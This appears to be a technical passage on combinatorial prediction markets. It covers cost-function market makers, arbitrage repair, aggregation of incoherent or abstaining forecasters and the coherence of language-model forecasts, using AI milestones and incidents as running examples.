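Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2011), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, built a general theory on this idea from five requirements. Splitting an order must not change its cost, every contract must always have a price, and buying a contract must never lower its price. No trade may guarantee a profit, and a trader with enough money must be able to move the prices to match any belief. They prove that a market maker meets all five only if it charges according to a convex cost function and its possible prices are exactly the convex hull.

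To build such a market maker, the sponsor chooses a set Π of allowed prices and a strictly convex function R. The cost function is then

C(q) = max (q·x − R(x)), taken over all prices x in Π,

where q lists how many of each contract traders hold and q·x is the value of those holdings at prices x. The x that gives the maximum is the current set of prices. If Π is the hull, the sponsor's maximum loss is the highest value of R at any payoff vector minus its lowest value in the hull. The joint LMSR has one contract per state and R(x) = b Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ. This R is 0 at every corner and −b ln N when all N states are equally likely, which gives the usual limit of b ln N.

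Working with the hull helps when it has a huge number of corners but few sides. For example, a market might take bets on the position in which each of fifteen milestones arrives. Its prices form a 15 × 15 table, and they are coherent whenever they are non-negative and every row and column adds up to 1. A program can optimize over such tables quickly, although LMSR pricing of the same bets is #P-hard.

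Cotton (2026) points out in *Non-Convex Market Makers* that arbitrage is impossible if every purchase costs at least the smallest amount it could pay out. This condition doesn't require convexity, which ensures that prices rise when people buy.

### How far prices can stray

Other hulls have too many sides to list, such as the hull for bets on which of two milestones arrives first. The prices of "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A" must add up to between 1 and 2, because one or two of the three statements must be true. Checking every group of three among fifteen milestones takes 910 inequalities, which is easy for a computer. Inequalities of this kind describe the hull exactly for up to four milestones, but Abernethy and colleagues cite a counterexample with thirteen, where some prices pass every check and still fit no probability distribution.

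Abernethy and colleagues prove that using this larger set of prices doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum loss, provided the opening prices are coherent. A trader who pushes prices out of the hull pays too much, and the next trader can collect the excess by pushing prices back in.

Making the set too small is dangerous, however. If the price of I could never rise above 0.90, traders who knew that an incident had occurred could keep buying at 0.90 and collecting 1, and the sponsor's loss would have no limit. The two conditions are therefore:

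- **No arbitrage:** all the prices that the market can reach lie in the convex hull.
- **Bounded loss:** prices can get as close as traders like to every payoff vector, and R is finite there.

The two separate markets on I and "M and I" meet the second condition but not the first.

### Repairing two prices

The market maker can itself exploit the contradiction by buying I at 0.25 and selling "M and I" at 0.30. With b = 100, a trade of x contracts moves a price's log-odds by x/100. The log-odds start at −1.099 and −0.847, so trading about 12.6 contracts on each side brings both prices to 0.274. The market maker pays 3.29 for the contracts on I and receives 3.61 for those on "M and I".

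| What happens | Receives on I | Owes on "M and I" | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Incident, no milestone | 12.6 | 0 | 12.9 |
| Milestone and incident | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.31 |

The market maker locks in a gain of 0.31 units. This lowers the most the sponsor can lose to traders from 259.0 to 258.7 units, but brings in no new cash because the market maker is trading between its own two markets. A trader who found the contradiction first would have taken the 0.31 units.

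This repair moves the prices to the nearest coherent ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergences for the two price changes are 0.00154 and 0.00160, and b times their sum is the 0.31 profit. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) gives the general result for convex cost functions, each of which has its own measure of distance, called a Bregman divergence. The largest guaranteed profit equals the distance from the current prices to the hull, and a trader earns it by moving the prices to the nearest point of the hull, a step called Bregman projection.

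The repair doesn't show which price was wrong. If the true probabilities are the running example's 0.25 and 0.20, it makes the price of I slightly worse and improves the other. Because LMSR profits match changes in the logarithmic score, a guaranteed profit means that the two prices together score better in every outcome. But both prices are now 0.274, which implies that an incident can't happen without the milestone. No trader expressed that belief; the prices are equal because the repair stops at the edge of the hull.

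Alternatively, the sponsor can leave the contradiction alone and charge a fee. Cotton proves that a fee at least as large as the incoherence removes the arbitrage. In this example, 0.025 per contract would be enough. However, a large fee makes the forecasts less precise, because traders won't correct errors smaller than the fee.

Something similar happens on Kalshi, where traders request a price for a combination and professional market makers reply with quotes, a system called request for quote. Rana and colleagues report that some of these quotes price a combination above one of its own parts, the same contradiction as in the example. In markets of similar size, they found that the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for single events. With gaps that wide around the example's prices, a trader would pay 0.276 for I and receive only 0.241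 for selling "M and I", so nobody could profit from the contradiction and it could remain.

### Adding constraints as people trade

With more contracts, the market maker needs a list of relationships to check. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) starts with a two-way LMSR market for each base event. When someone asks about a pair of events, the market maker adds a market on the pair's four joint outcomes. A contract on three or more events gets its own two-way market. The number of markets therefore grows only with the number of contracts people use.

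Each new market comes with linear constraints. For instance, the prices of "M and I" and "M without I" must add up to the price of M. Longer combinations have exponentially many possible constraints, so the program uses constraint generation, in which it searches for a constraint that the current prices violate badly and adds it to the list.

A contract pays if at least one of the milestone (M), the incident (I) and the law (L) occurs. Contracts on the single events cost 0.50 for M, 0.25 for I and 0.30 for L. Contracts that pay only if both events in a pair occur cost 0.20 for M and I, 0.18 for M and L, and 0.15 for I and L.

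| Constraint | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least the price of any one event | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least the prices of some of the events, minus all pairs among them | 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.18 | 0.62 |
| At most the prices of all three, minus two of the pairs | 1.05 − 0.20 − 0.18 | 0.67 |

The joint forecast gives 0.64. The first constraint alone allows any price from 0.50 to 1, and the other two narrow that range to five percentage points.

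When prices violate a constraint, the constraint identifies a bundle of contracts that costs less than its minimum payout. The market maker buys the bundle until the prices satisfy the constraint, and keeps the profit. Dudík and colleagues prove that the sponsor's loss is at most the loss limit for the separate markets minus the total gains from these purchases. They argue that this also improves incentives, since traders can no longer make money just by having faster computers and must contribute information.

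The method is practical because it separates trades from repairs. In the original framework, a program that discovers constraints as it runs would have to find them all before quoting each price. Here, the program quotes a price immediately and looks for contradictions afterwards.

Dudík and colleagues tested their market on about 366,000 probability estimates from a survey of 16,000 people before the 2008 US presidential election. They treated each estimate as a trader with a fixed budget. On a subset with ten states, small enough for an exact joint LMSR, their market beat separate markets at all but the smallest budgets. It had the best quadratic score of the three designs and roughly matched the joint LMSR on the logarithmic score. With all fifty states, the joint LMSR couldn't run, but their market again beat separate markets.

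Adding constraints didn't always help, since the simplest constraints alone gave better forecasts than the full set for contracts on exactly two states. The simulated traders were also based on survey answers from people who had no money at stake and never saw a price. Real traders might have stopped trying to move a price that the program kept moving back. In the simulation, these repairs protected the market from traders with large budgets and extreme opinions, and the market maker made a profit when budgets were largest.

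### Building prices from valid outcomes

Linear constraints can miss contradictions. Kroer and colleagues therefore add a second kind of repair, which uses an integer-programming solver, a program that finds the best solution when the variables must be whole numbers. The sponsor gives each contract a variable that is 1 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't, and writes inequalities that only possible outcomes satisfy. For M, I and "M and I", these are

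z(M and I) ≤ z(M), z(M and I) ≤ z(I), and z(M and I) ≥ z(M) + z(I) − 1.

The program then finds the nearest coherent prices with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm:

1. It keeps a short list of valid outcomes and finds the mixture of them whose prices are closest to the market's.
2. The solver finds the valid outcome that points most directly towards the market's prices from there.
3. The program adds that outcome to the list and repeats.

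Suppose the list for the two-contract example starts with "no incident" and "incident, no milestone". Any mixture of these two outcomes gives "M and I" a price of 0, but the market price is 0.30, so the solver returns "milestone and incident". The best mixture then puts a weight of 0.726 on "no incident", 0.274 on "milestone and incident", and 0 on "incident, no milestone". No valid outcome can bring the mixture closer to the market prices, and both contracts are priced at 0.274, as before.

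The solver has to find only one outcome at a time. This is still NP-hard in general, but solvers can often do this quickly even when there are far too many outcomes for exact LMSR pricing.

Because every mixture is coherent, the program can also stop early. At each step it calculates a limit on how much closer it could still get. If it has moved the prices by more than this limit, the move cannot lose money. It normally continues until it has secured a chosen share of the available arbitrage profit. If a new trade interrupts it before it reaches a safe point, the prices stay as they were.

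The slope of the LMSR's distance measure becomes infinite when a price reaches 0 or 1. Kroer and colleagues avoid this by working inside a slightly smaller copy of the hull and enlarging it as the algorithm converges.

### A basketball tournament with 2⁶³ outcomes

Kroer and colleagues tested the method on bets from Predictalot, a play-money market that Yahoo ran for the 63 games of the 2010 US college basketball tournament. People bet on winners of games, on how many games a team would win, and on comparisons such as whether Duke would win more games than Cornell.

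Yahoo estimated LMSR prices by random sampling. *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2012) notes that, with this approach, two quotes for the same contract can differ even if nobody has traded in between, and traders can exploit the difference. Yahoo drew a fresh sample for each purchase to prevent the simplest form of this exploitation, so some people paid a price quite different from the one they had seen.

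The test replayed 63,689 of the 93,036 original bets under three market designs: separate LMSR markets, separate markets with linear constraints, and a version that added Bregman projection. Each bet became an order with a fixed budget and a random price limit at or above the price the bettor had paid. Each projection could take up to 30 minutes on an ordinary workstation.

It completed none until 45 games were over. From then on, projection clearly improved the forecasts. The table shows the median improvement in the average logarithmic score over linear constraints alone.

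| Period | All questions | Contracts people bought |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Excluding the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| After the first completed projection | 38% | 9% |

In the last row, 18 games were left, so there were at most 262,144 possible results, few enough for an ordinary table. The method therefore didn't manage a full repair at a size where listing every result to compute exact prices was impractical. Kroer and colleagues expected faster hardware and longer time limits to help, and the replay took only about five hours for bets that had originally spanned 22 days. Solvers and computers have also improved since 2016, so a new test could go better.

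Before each projection, the solver checks which contracts the completed games have already decided, even if nobody has officially settled them, and fixes their prices at 0 or 1. This step was fast even at full size, and it gave the market a small advantage before the first projection.

In a basketball tournament, games end every few days and each result shrinks the problem, whereas forty AI questions with the same deadline could all stay open until the last month. But AI questions have fewer logical relationships than a tournament, so a solver may find valid outcomes much faster.

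### Logic without correlation

When few of the events are logically related, repairs are easy but less useful. A milestone makes an incident more likely but not certain, so separate markets on the two events are coherent at any prices. If a trader raises the milestone's price from 0.50 to 0.80, the incident's price doesn't move, because there is no inconsistency to repair.

The events become connected only if the sponsor adds a four-way market on the pair. Suppose that market opens with the running example's probabilities and all three markets have b = 100. The table shows what happens when a trader raises the price of M to 0.80 and the market maker then removes all arbitrage.

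| | M | I | "M and I" | I given M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Joint LMSR or dependency network | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Separate markets after repair | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The repair passes on some of the news, but much less than the network does. It also undoes nearly half of the trader's change to M, because the pair market still has M at 0.50 and the program takes both markets' prices into account. The conditional forecast falls from 0.40 to 0.37 although nobody bet on it, so the repaired market lacks the LMSR's modularity.

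The designs also give sponsors different guarantees.

| | Dependency network | Linear constraints | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent prices | Always, if the calculation is exact | Only as far as the constraints go | After a completed projection |
| Maximum loss | That of one joint market | Total for the separate markets, less gains from repairs | Same as for linear constraints |
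| Main obstacle | High treewidth | Contradictions that the constraints miss | Solver time |

For forty events that start at even odds, a joint LMSR with b = 100 can lose up to 2,773 units. Separate markets with the same b on all forty events and all 780 pairs can lose up to about 110,900, before subtracting any gains from repairs. Dudík and colleagues suggest a smaller b for complicated contracts, which limits the total loss but makes those prices easier to move.

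A sponsor with a good idea of how AI events depend on each other is therefore better off with a network, as long as its treewidth stays low. Repairs suit groups of questions with strict logical links, such as one milestone with several deadlines, or an overall incident count and its categories. They can also protect a market whose contracts nobody planned in advance.

### Newer methods and working exchanges

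Several recent designs extend the convex framework. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) changes how the market maker charges for trades so that it earns more, while still guaranteeing no arbitrage and bounded loss. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that exact prices are hard to compute for another kind of market maker, and then approximates its cost function. Like the method of Kroer and colleagues, the approximation relies on a program that finds an extreme outcome, here the one on which traders hold the most contracts. Finding that outcome takes polynomial time for date ranges, and existing solvers often work well for contracts of the form "A or B". *Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications* (2026) instead looks for better data structures for exact pricing, which would make repair unnecessary.

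The largest exchanges use none of these designs. They prefer order books, according to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), because a cost-function market maker needs a subsidy for every market, which is impractical across thousands of markets. The market maker's formula also can't change after launch, whereas professional traders can adjust their quotes when news arrives. US derivatives rules, which cover Kalshi, are also written for order books.

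An exchange relies on traders to correct contradictory prices. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes how they do this with two markets on the same state election, one on the winner and one on the winning margin. If "Democrat wins" and all the Republican margins together cost less than 1, a trader can buy the whole set and be sure that one contract pays. Cotton cites an estimate that Polymarket traders made $39.6 million by correcting logical contradictions.

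Traders will do this only if the profit exceeds the fees and the cost of finding the contradiction, as Cotton also notes. The contradiction between I and "M and I" was worth 0.31 units in a market where the sponsor had about 259 units at risk. In a small market on AI incidents, a trader might not bother to look for one.

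## What happens when a forecaster's beliefs contradict each other?

A trader's beliefs can contradict each other even if the market maker keeps its own prices coherent. For example, a trader might give a serious AI incident (I) a 25% chance, but give the capability milestone and an incident together ("M and I") a 30% chance. No probability distribution fits both numbers, because "M and I" can't happen without an incident.

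Market prices can also end up matching nobody's beliefs when forecasters have partial beliefs, with no view on most of the events, or when they have a complete and coherent view but not enough money to move the prices to it. Contradictory beliefs need correcting, but people with partial beliefs only need to be able to skip questions. A small budget matters less if other traders share the same view.

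### How often people contradict themselves

People normally contradict themselves when they judge many related events. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students answered coherently, but their estimates were close to a coherent set of probabilities. One common error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people give a combination of events a higher probability than one of its parts. Even experts make this error, as *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, notes. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reports that superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. Language models also contradict themselves, as the next section describes.

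*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) measures the size of a contradiction by the loss an opponent could force on the forecaster, scaled by the size of the bets. In the example, an opponent could sell the trader "M and I" at 0.30 and buy I from them at 0.25, and the trader would lose at least 0.05 whatever happened. The trader risks 0.30 on the first bet and 0.75 on the second, so the certain loss is about 5% of the money at risk. Other ways of scaling the loss give different figures.

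### Trading on contradictory beliefs

Suppose this trader enters a joint LMSR market with b = 100 and the running example's prices, 0.25 for I and 0.20 for "M and I". The trader agrees with the first price but raises the second to 0.30, their own estimate. The market maker then raises I to 0.344, so the trader lowers it back to 0.25. That trade reduces "M and I" to 0.218, which is again below the trader's estimate.

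| | I | "M and I" | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prices | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Trader raises "M and I" | 0.344 | 0.30 | 0.563 |
| Trader lowers I | 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.518 |
| Trader raises "M and I" again | 0.328 | 0.30 | 0.569 |
| Trader lowers I again | 0.25 | 0.228 | 0.528 |

The prices are coherent at every step, but they depend on which price the trader changed last and on the trader's budget. With 50 units, the trader would run out of money in the second round, leaving "M and I" at 0.255 and I at 0.285.

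| What happens | Profit after one round | Profit after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone and incident | +8.7 | +13.2 |
| Incident, no milestone | −45.2 | −83.6 |
| No incident | 0 | 0 |

Each round amounts to a conditional bet that the milestone will arrive if there is an incident. The market's conditional probability rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and then 0.91. The trader's beliefs imply a conditional probability of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which no price can reach, so the trader always sees a reason to continue. Each further round adds at least 25 units to the possible loss, while the total gain can never exceed 22.3 units.

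A trader betting with an LMSR market maker can't lose in every outcome unless somebody else moves the prices between the trader's bets. The market's probabilities always add up to 1, so if only the trader moves them, lowering some means raising others, and the trader profits if one of the outcomes that rose occurs.

### Correcting the beliefs first

The forecaster could instead move their beliefs to the nearest coherent ones before trading. If squared error measures the distance, both numbers become 0.275. The table shows the total Brier penalty for the two forecasts (lower is better).

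| What happens | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.15250 | 0.15125 | 0.00125 |
| Milestone and incident | 1.05250 | 1.05125 | 0.00125 |
| Incident, no milestone | 0.65250 | 0.60125 | 0.05125 |

The corrected forecast scores better in every outcome. The Brier penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the point that represents the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts form the convex hull of these outcome points, and the original forecast lies outside it. Moving the forecast to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to every outcome point. The smallest improvement across the outcomes equals the squared distance moved, 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

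Predd and colleagues' theorem on proper scoring rules, from the first section, works the same way but uses each rule's Bregman divergence instead of squared distance. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, restate the theorem to include the size of the improvement, with the corrected forecast beating the original in every outcome by at least the divergence between them. The original proof assumed that the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker conditions are enough.

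The guarantee applies only to the total score, so the forecaster can still do worse on a single question. If no incident occurs, for example, staying at 0.25 would have scored better on that question. The gain in total score can also be very small.

The choice of distance matters most for small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI, but only 0.1% to a catastrophe from any cause. Squared error moves both numbers to about 5%, while the divergence for the logarithmic score moves both to about 1%. Hess and Levine show why the results differ. When several people estimate the same event, the logarithmic score's divergence gives the geometric mean of their odds, while reversing the order of its two arguments gives the plain average of their probabilities. The reversed version gives the maximum-likelihood estimate if each expert reports the share of independently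 observed trials in which the event happened, and experts with more trials get more weight. Nobody has observed repeated trials of an AI catastrophe, so this argument doesn't settle which distance to use when forecasting one.

### Combining people who skip questions

The same kind of correction can combine a panel's forecasts. Even if each person's forecasts are coherent, averaging them can produce a contradiction when people answer different questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with three judges, here called Alice, Bob and Chris.

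| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Nearest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | no answer | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.20 | no answer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and B | no answer | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the method behind the last column in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). Their coherent approximation principle is to use the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from everyone's answers. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the underlying idea "minimal mutilation". If everyone is coherent and answers every question, the result is the plain average. Experts can choose which events to assess, an advantage that *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* emphasizes. For example, an AI incident specialist could skip questions about when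 the milestone will arrive.

Finding the exact answer is NP-hard in general, and Osherson and Vardi's approximation took hours on large panels. The *Scalable Algorithms* method of Predd and colleagues takes a small group of related forecasts, such as A, B and "A and B", and moves them to the nearest coherent values. It does the same for each group in turn, then repeats the whole process. No pass can worsen the total Brier score, whatever the outcomes. On an ordinary computer of the time, the method combined 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds. The final forecasts may still contain contradictions that involve several groups.

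They tested the method on five sets of forecasts with known outcomes. Each person had judged 10 single events and 24 combinations of two. The table shows the average Brier scores.

| Forecasts about | Original | Each person corrected | Plain average | Panel corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
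| A basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Another basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person's answers lowered (improved) their scores by between 9% and 19%, which suggests that the contradictions were substantial. But the corrected individual forecasts for stocks and housing were still worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. Only the joint correction scored better than 0.25 in all five sets.

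The researchers also measured how much higher people's probabilities were for events that happened than for events that didn't. On this measure, the joint correction did worse than individual correction in four of the five sets, so some of its advantage on the Brier score probably comes from making forecasts less extreme.

### Giving coherent people more weight

A forecaster's contradictions may also indicate how much they know. Collins and colleagues measure incoherence as the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent ones. The trader who gave 0.25 and 0.30 has an incoherence of √0.00125, or about 0.035. One formula for their weight in the average is

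weight = exp(−β × incoherence),

where β sets how severe the penalty is. A coherent forecaster has a weight of 1. The trader's weight is 0.70 if β is 10, and 0.03 if β is 100.

Collins and colleagues tested such weights on two older sets of answers. In the first, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, or one of the two was the first person on the moon. In the second, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle. Compared with equal weights, the best versions reduced the average error by 21.4% on the first set and 38.0% on the second. These versions were selected from many combinations of formula, β and group size, so a sponsor who had to choose one in advance should expect a smaller reduction. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports improvements of up to 30% over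 a simple average, but its method also corrects each person's answers.

Weighting has also worked on actual forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made before the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility gave significantly more accurate results than the unweighted correction.

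Someone who answers 50% to everything can be perfectly coherent without knowing anything. Four people in the turtle experiments did this. In large simulated groups with a severe penalty for incoherence, their answers sometimes dominated the average and made it worse.

In the trivia task, weighting worked better when related statements were far apart than when people saw them together. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know the answer stay consistent without trying, whereas others need to see the statements side by side to do so. Separating the statements may help less with AI forecasts, because nobody knows whether the milestone will arrive by 2027 the way people know who first walked on the moon. Coherence on one topic was also a poor guide to accuracy on others in the trivia task.

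### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts are harder to correct. Suppose one forecaster gives the milestone a 20% chance, an incident a 20% chance if the milestone arrives, and both together a 4% chance. Another gives 80%, 80% and 64%. Both forecasts are coherent, but their average of 50%, 50% and 34% is not, because 50% of 50% is 25%. The set of coherent forecasts is therefore not convex when it includes conditional forecasts, and the geometric argument for correction fails.

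Two corrections can sometimes be equally good. Suppose a panel has already agreed on a probability of 0.10 for "M and I", meaning that the milestone is reached and an incident occurs. A new forecaster gives 0.9 to the milestone and 0.9 to an incident if the milestone is reached. Measured by squared error, the nearest pairs consistent with the panel's 0.10 are about 0.77 and 0.13, or 0.13 and 0.77. The first pair makes the milestone likely and an incident after it unlikely, while the second reverses this.

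Testing a fixed set of numbers for arbitrage is still a linear problem. If a forecaster says that P(I given M) is 0.3, the test looks for state probabilities that satisfy

P(M and I) = 0.3 × P(M).

The equation is linear because both sides are sums of unknown state probabilities and 0.3 is a constant. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* discusses how linear programming can find and resolve contradictions. The problem becomes harder to solve if the program can also change the 0.3, because it must multiply two unknowns. A sponsor who trusts the conditional forecast can hold it fixed and correct only the other numbers, which keeps the feasible set convex.

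Collins and colleagues used a nonlinear optimizer for the turtle experiments and corrected the conditional and unconditional answers separately to keep the problem manageable. Weighting by the resulting measure of incoherence still reduced errors substantially, even though the dominance theorem no longer guaranteed an improvement.

### Coherent beliefs, small budgets

A trader with too little money to move every price to match their beliefs may move some prices in the wrong direction. Suppose b is 100, and a coherent trader has the beliefs in the table and cares only about their average profit.

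| | Opening price | Trader's belief | Price after trading with 20 units | Price after trading with 161 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone and incident | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.345 | 0.60 |
| Milestone, no incident | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.246 | 0.30 |
| No milestone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.409 | 0.10 |

With 20 units, the trader does best by spending everything on "M and I", because the market underprices it most. This lowers the price of "milestone, no incident" from 0.30 to 0.246, although the trader thought 0.30 was right. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) describes how prices move as the budget grows, and cites a proof by Fortnow and Sami that prices don't always move towards a budget-limited trader's beliefs.

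Later traders with the same beliefs can move prices the rest of the way. Devanur and colleagues call a market budget additive if two traders with the same beliefs move prices as far as one trader with their combined budget would. A joint LMSR with a contract on every state has this property, and so do separate LMSR markets on independent questions. In the example, nine traders with 20 units each could move all three prices to their shared belief. The quadratic rule isn't always budget additive.

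A trader's tolerance for risk also affects how much their beliefs influence the price. Pennock and Wellman (1997) study people with constant risk aversion who trade with each other in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*. The odds implied by the price are the geometric mean of the traders' odds, weighted by how much risk each trader tolerates. If one trader gives an incident a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, the price is 0.25 when both tolerate the same amount of risk. It rises to 0.37 if the second trader tolerates three times as much, whether or not that trader is better informed.

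### What a sponsor can do

The easiest policy is to let incoherent traders lose money, since a trader with less money has less influence. But this could take a long time. If the opening prices in the earlier example are right, the trader loses only half a unit on average in the first round, and doesn't learn the result until the questions resolve. The trader may also know something useful about one of the events, and the market loses that information if they stop trading.

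A trading screen could show a bet's implications before the trader confirms it. Someone about to raise the probability of "M and I" to 30% would see that this also raises the chance of an incident to 34% and of the milestone to 56%. They might then realize that they wanted a conditional bet. But a bet in a market with forty events can change dozens of other prices, and the trader may not know which of their beliefs is wrong, or may just adopt the market's numbers. Showing related probabilities together would also make coherence less useful as a sign of expertise.

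Alternatively, people could report their beliefs, and a program could correct those beliefs and trade on their behalf. The corrected beliefs in the example are 0.275 for both I and "M and I", so they give an incident without the milestone a probability of zero. The LMSR would require an unlimited deposit to move the market's probability to zero, so the program would have to stop short of that. It would still be betting on a belief the person never expressed.

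If the sponsor pays by scoring rule, whoever runs this program also has an incentive to hide disagreements. Suppose two clients give the same event 20% and 80%. Their Brier penalties add up to 0.68 whatever happens, but if the program reports 50% for both, the total is 0.50. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that forecasters who disagree about a yes/no event can gain in this way under any strictly proper rule. An intermediary could pay the clients what they would have earned separately and keep the difference. The gain follows from the dominance theorem, because two different probabilities for the same event are incoherent when treated as one forecast.

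A sponsor can also prevent contradictions by limiting what each person may edit. For example, the two answers in a Metaculus conditional pair can't contradict each other or a forecast for the condition. But some people know more about a combination than about its parts. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a security expert who can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack in a particular city and also the chance of one in any city. Asking only questions that can't conflict would lose some of that knowledge.

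Coherent market prices may matter more if the traders aren't coherent. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, compared an LMSR on several mutually exclusive outcomes with a separate market for each outcome, assuming that every trader has coherent beliefs. With b adjusted to give both designs the same bias, neither needed more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach the same accuracy. They say experimental evidence suggests the LMSR could have a further advantage if traders are incoherent or know about only some of the events, but they leave most of that question to later work. Both conditions are likely in a market that covers AI capabilities, incidents and laws.

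### Coherence in the limit

Correcting a forecast requires knowing how the events are logically related. People often don't know, and even a computer may need an impractical amount of time to work out every implication. Logical induction, a theory that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, allows for these limits. It describes a program that assigns prices to logical statements, such as unproven mathematical conjectures, and revises the prices every day.

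In this theory, traders are computer programs that must choose their trades in polynomial time. Prices meet the theory's standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices, although far too slowly for practical use, and that the prices converge to coherent probabilities. On any particular day, the prices can still contradict each other, as long as no trader can keep profiting from the contradictions forever. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee coherent prices by any given date, such as the end of 2027.

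## How coherent are AI forecasters, and can they supply the missing trades?

Forty yes/no events form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and people will never trade on more than a few of them. In the conditional trees study, even 16 combinations of four events were considered too much work to ask of the AI experts. Language models can answer such questions cheaply. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) collected 365,100 forecasts, about 34 times as many as it would take to get one forecast for each of forty events and all their pairs and triples.

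### Measuring a contradiction

One way to measure incoherence is to treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate how much an opponent could be certain of winning. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine that each forecast is the price in a separate LMSR market with b = 1. Suppose a model gives the milestone a 50% chance and "no milestone" a 60% chance. The opponent sells both, moving the prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505. The profit is

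ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) ≈ 0.010 if the milestone arrives, and

ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) ≈ 0.010 if it doesn't.

Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, so this pair is right at that threshold.

Andrews and Sarkar instead use a linear program to find the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one of their examples, a model forecasts a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. An opponent who buys a third of a unit of each of the first two and sells a third of a unit of the third makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.011 whatever the return. This is also the forecasts' distance from coherence, since any coherent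 set of probabilities differs from at least one of the forecasts by at least 0.011.

| Contradiction | Profit against LMSR | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone 50%, no milestone 60% | 0.0102 | 0.0500 |
| Milestone 89%, no milestone 1% | 0.0571 | 0.0500 |
| Incident 25%, milestone and incident 30% | 0.0031 | 0.0250 |
| Any catastrophe 0.1%, AI catastrophe 1% | 0.0047 | 0.0045 |

The LMSR measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1, but the tenfold contradiction about a catastrophe still looks minor on both measures. A sponsor who cares about rare outcomes should also check the ratios.

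### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date. The models saw the previous 60 daily returns and forecast the next one. The researchers divided possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, at 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). More capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B on this task, so a sponsor can't assume that the strongest model is the most coherent.

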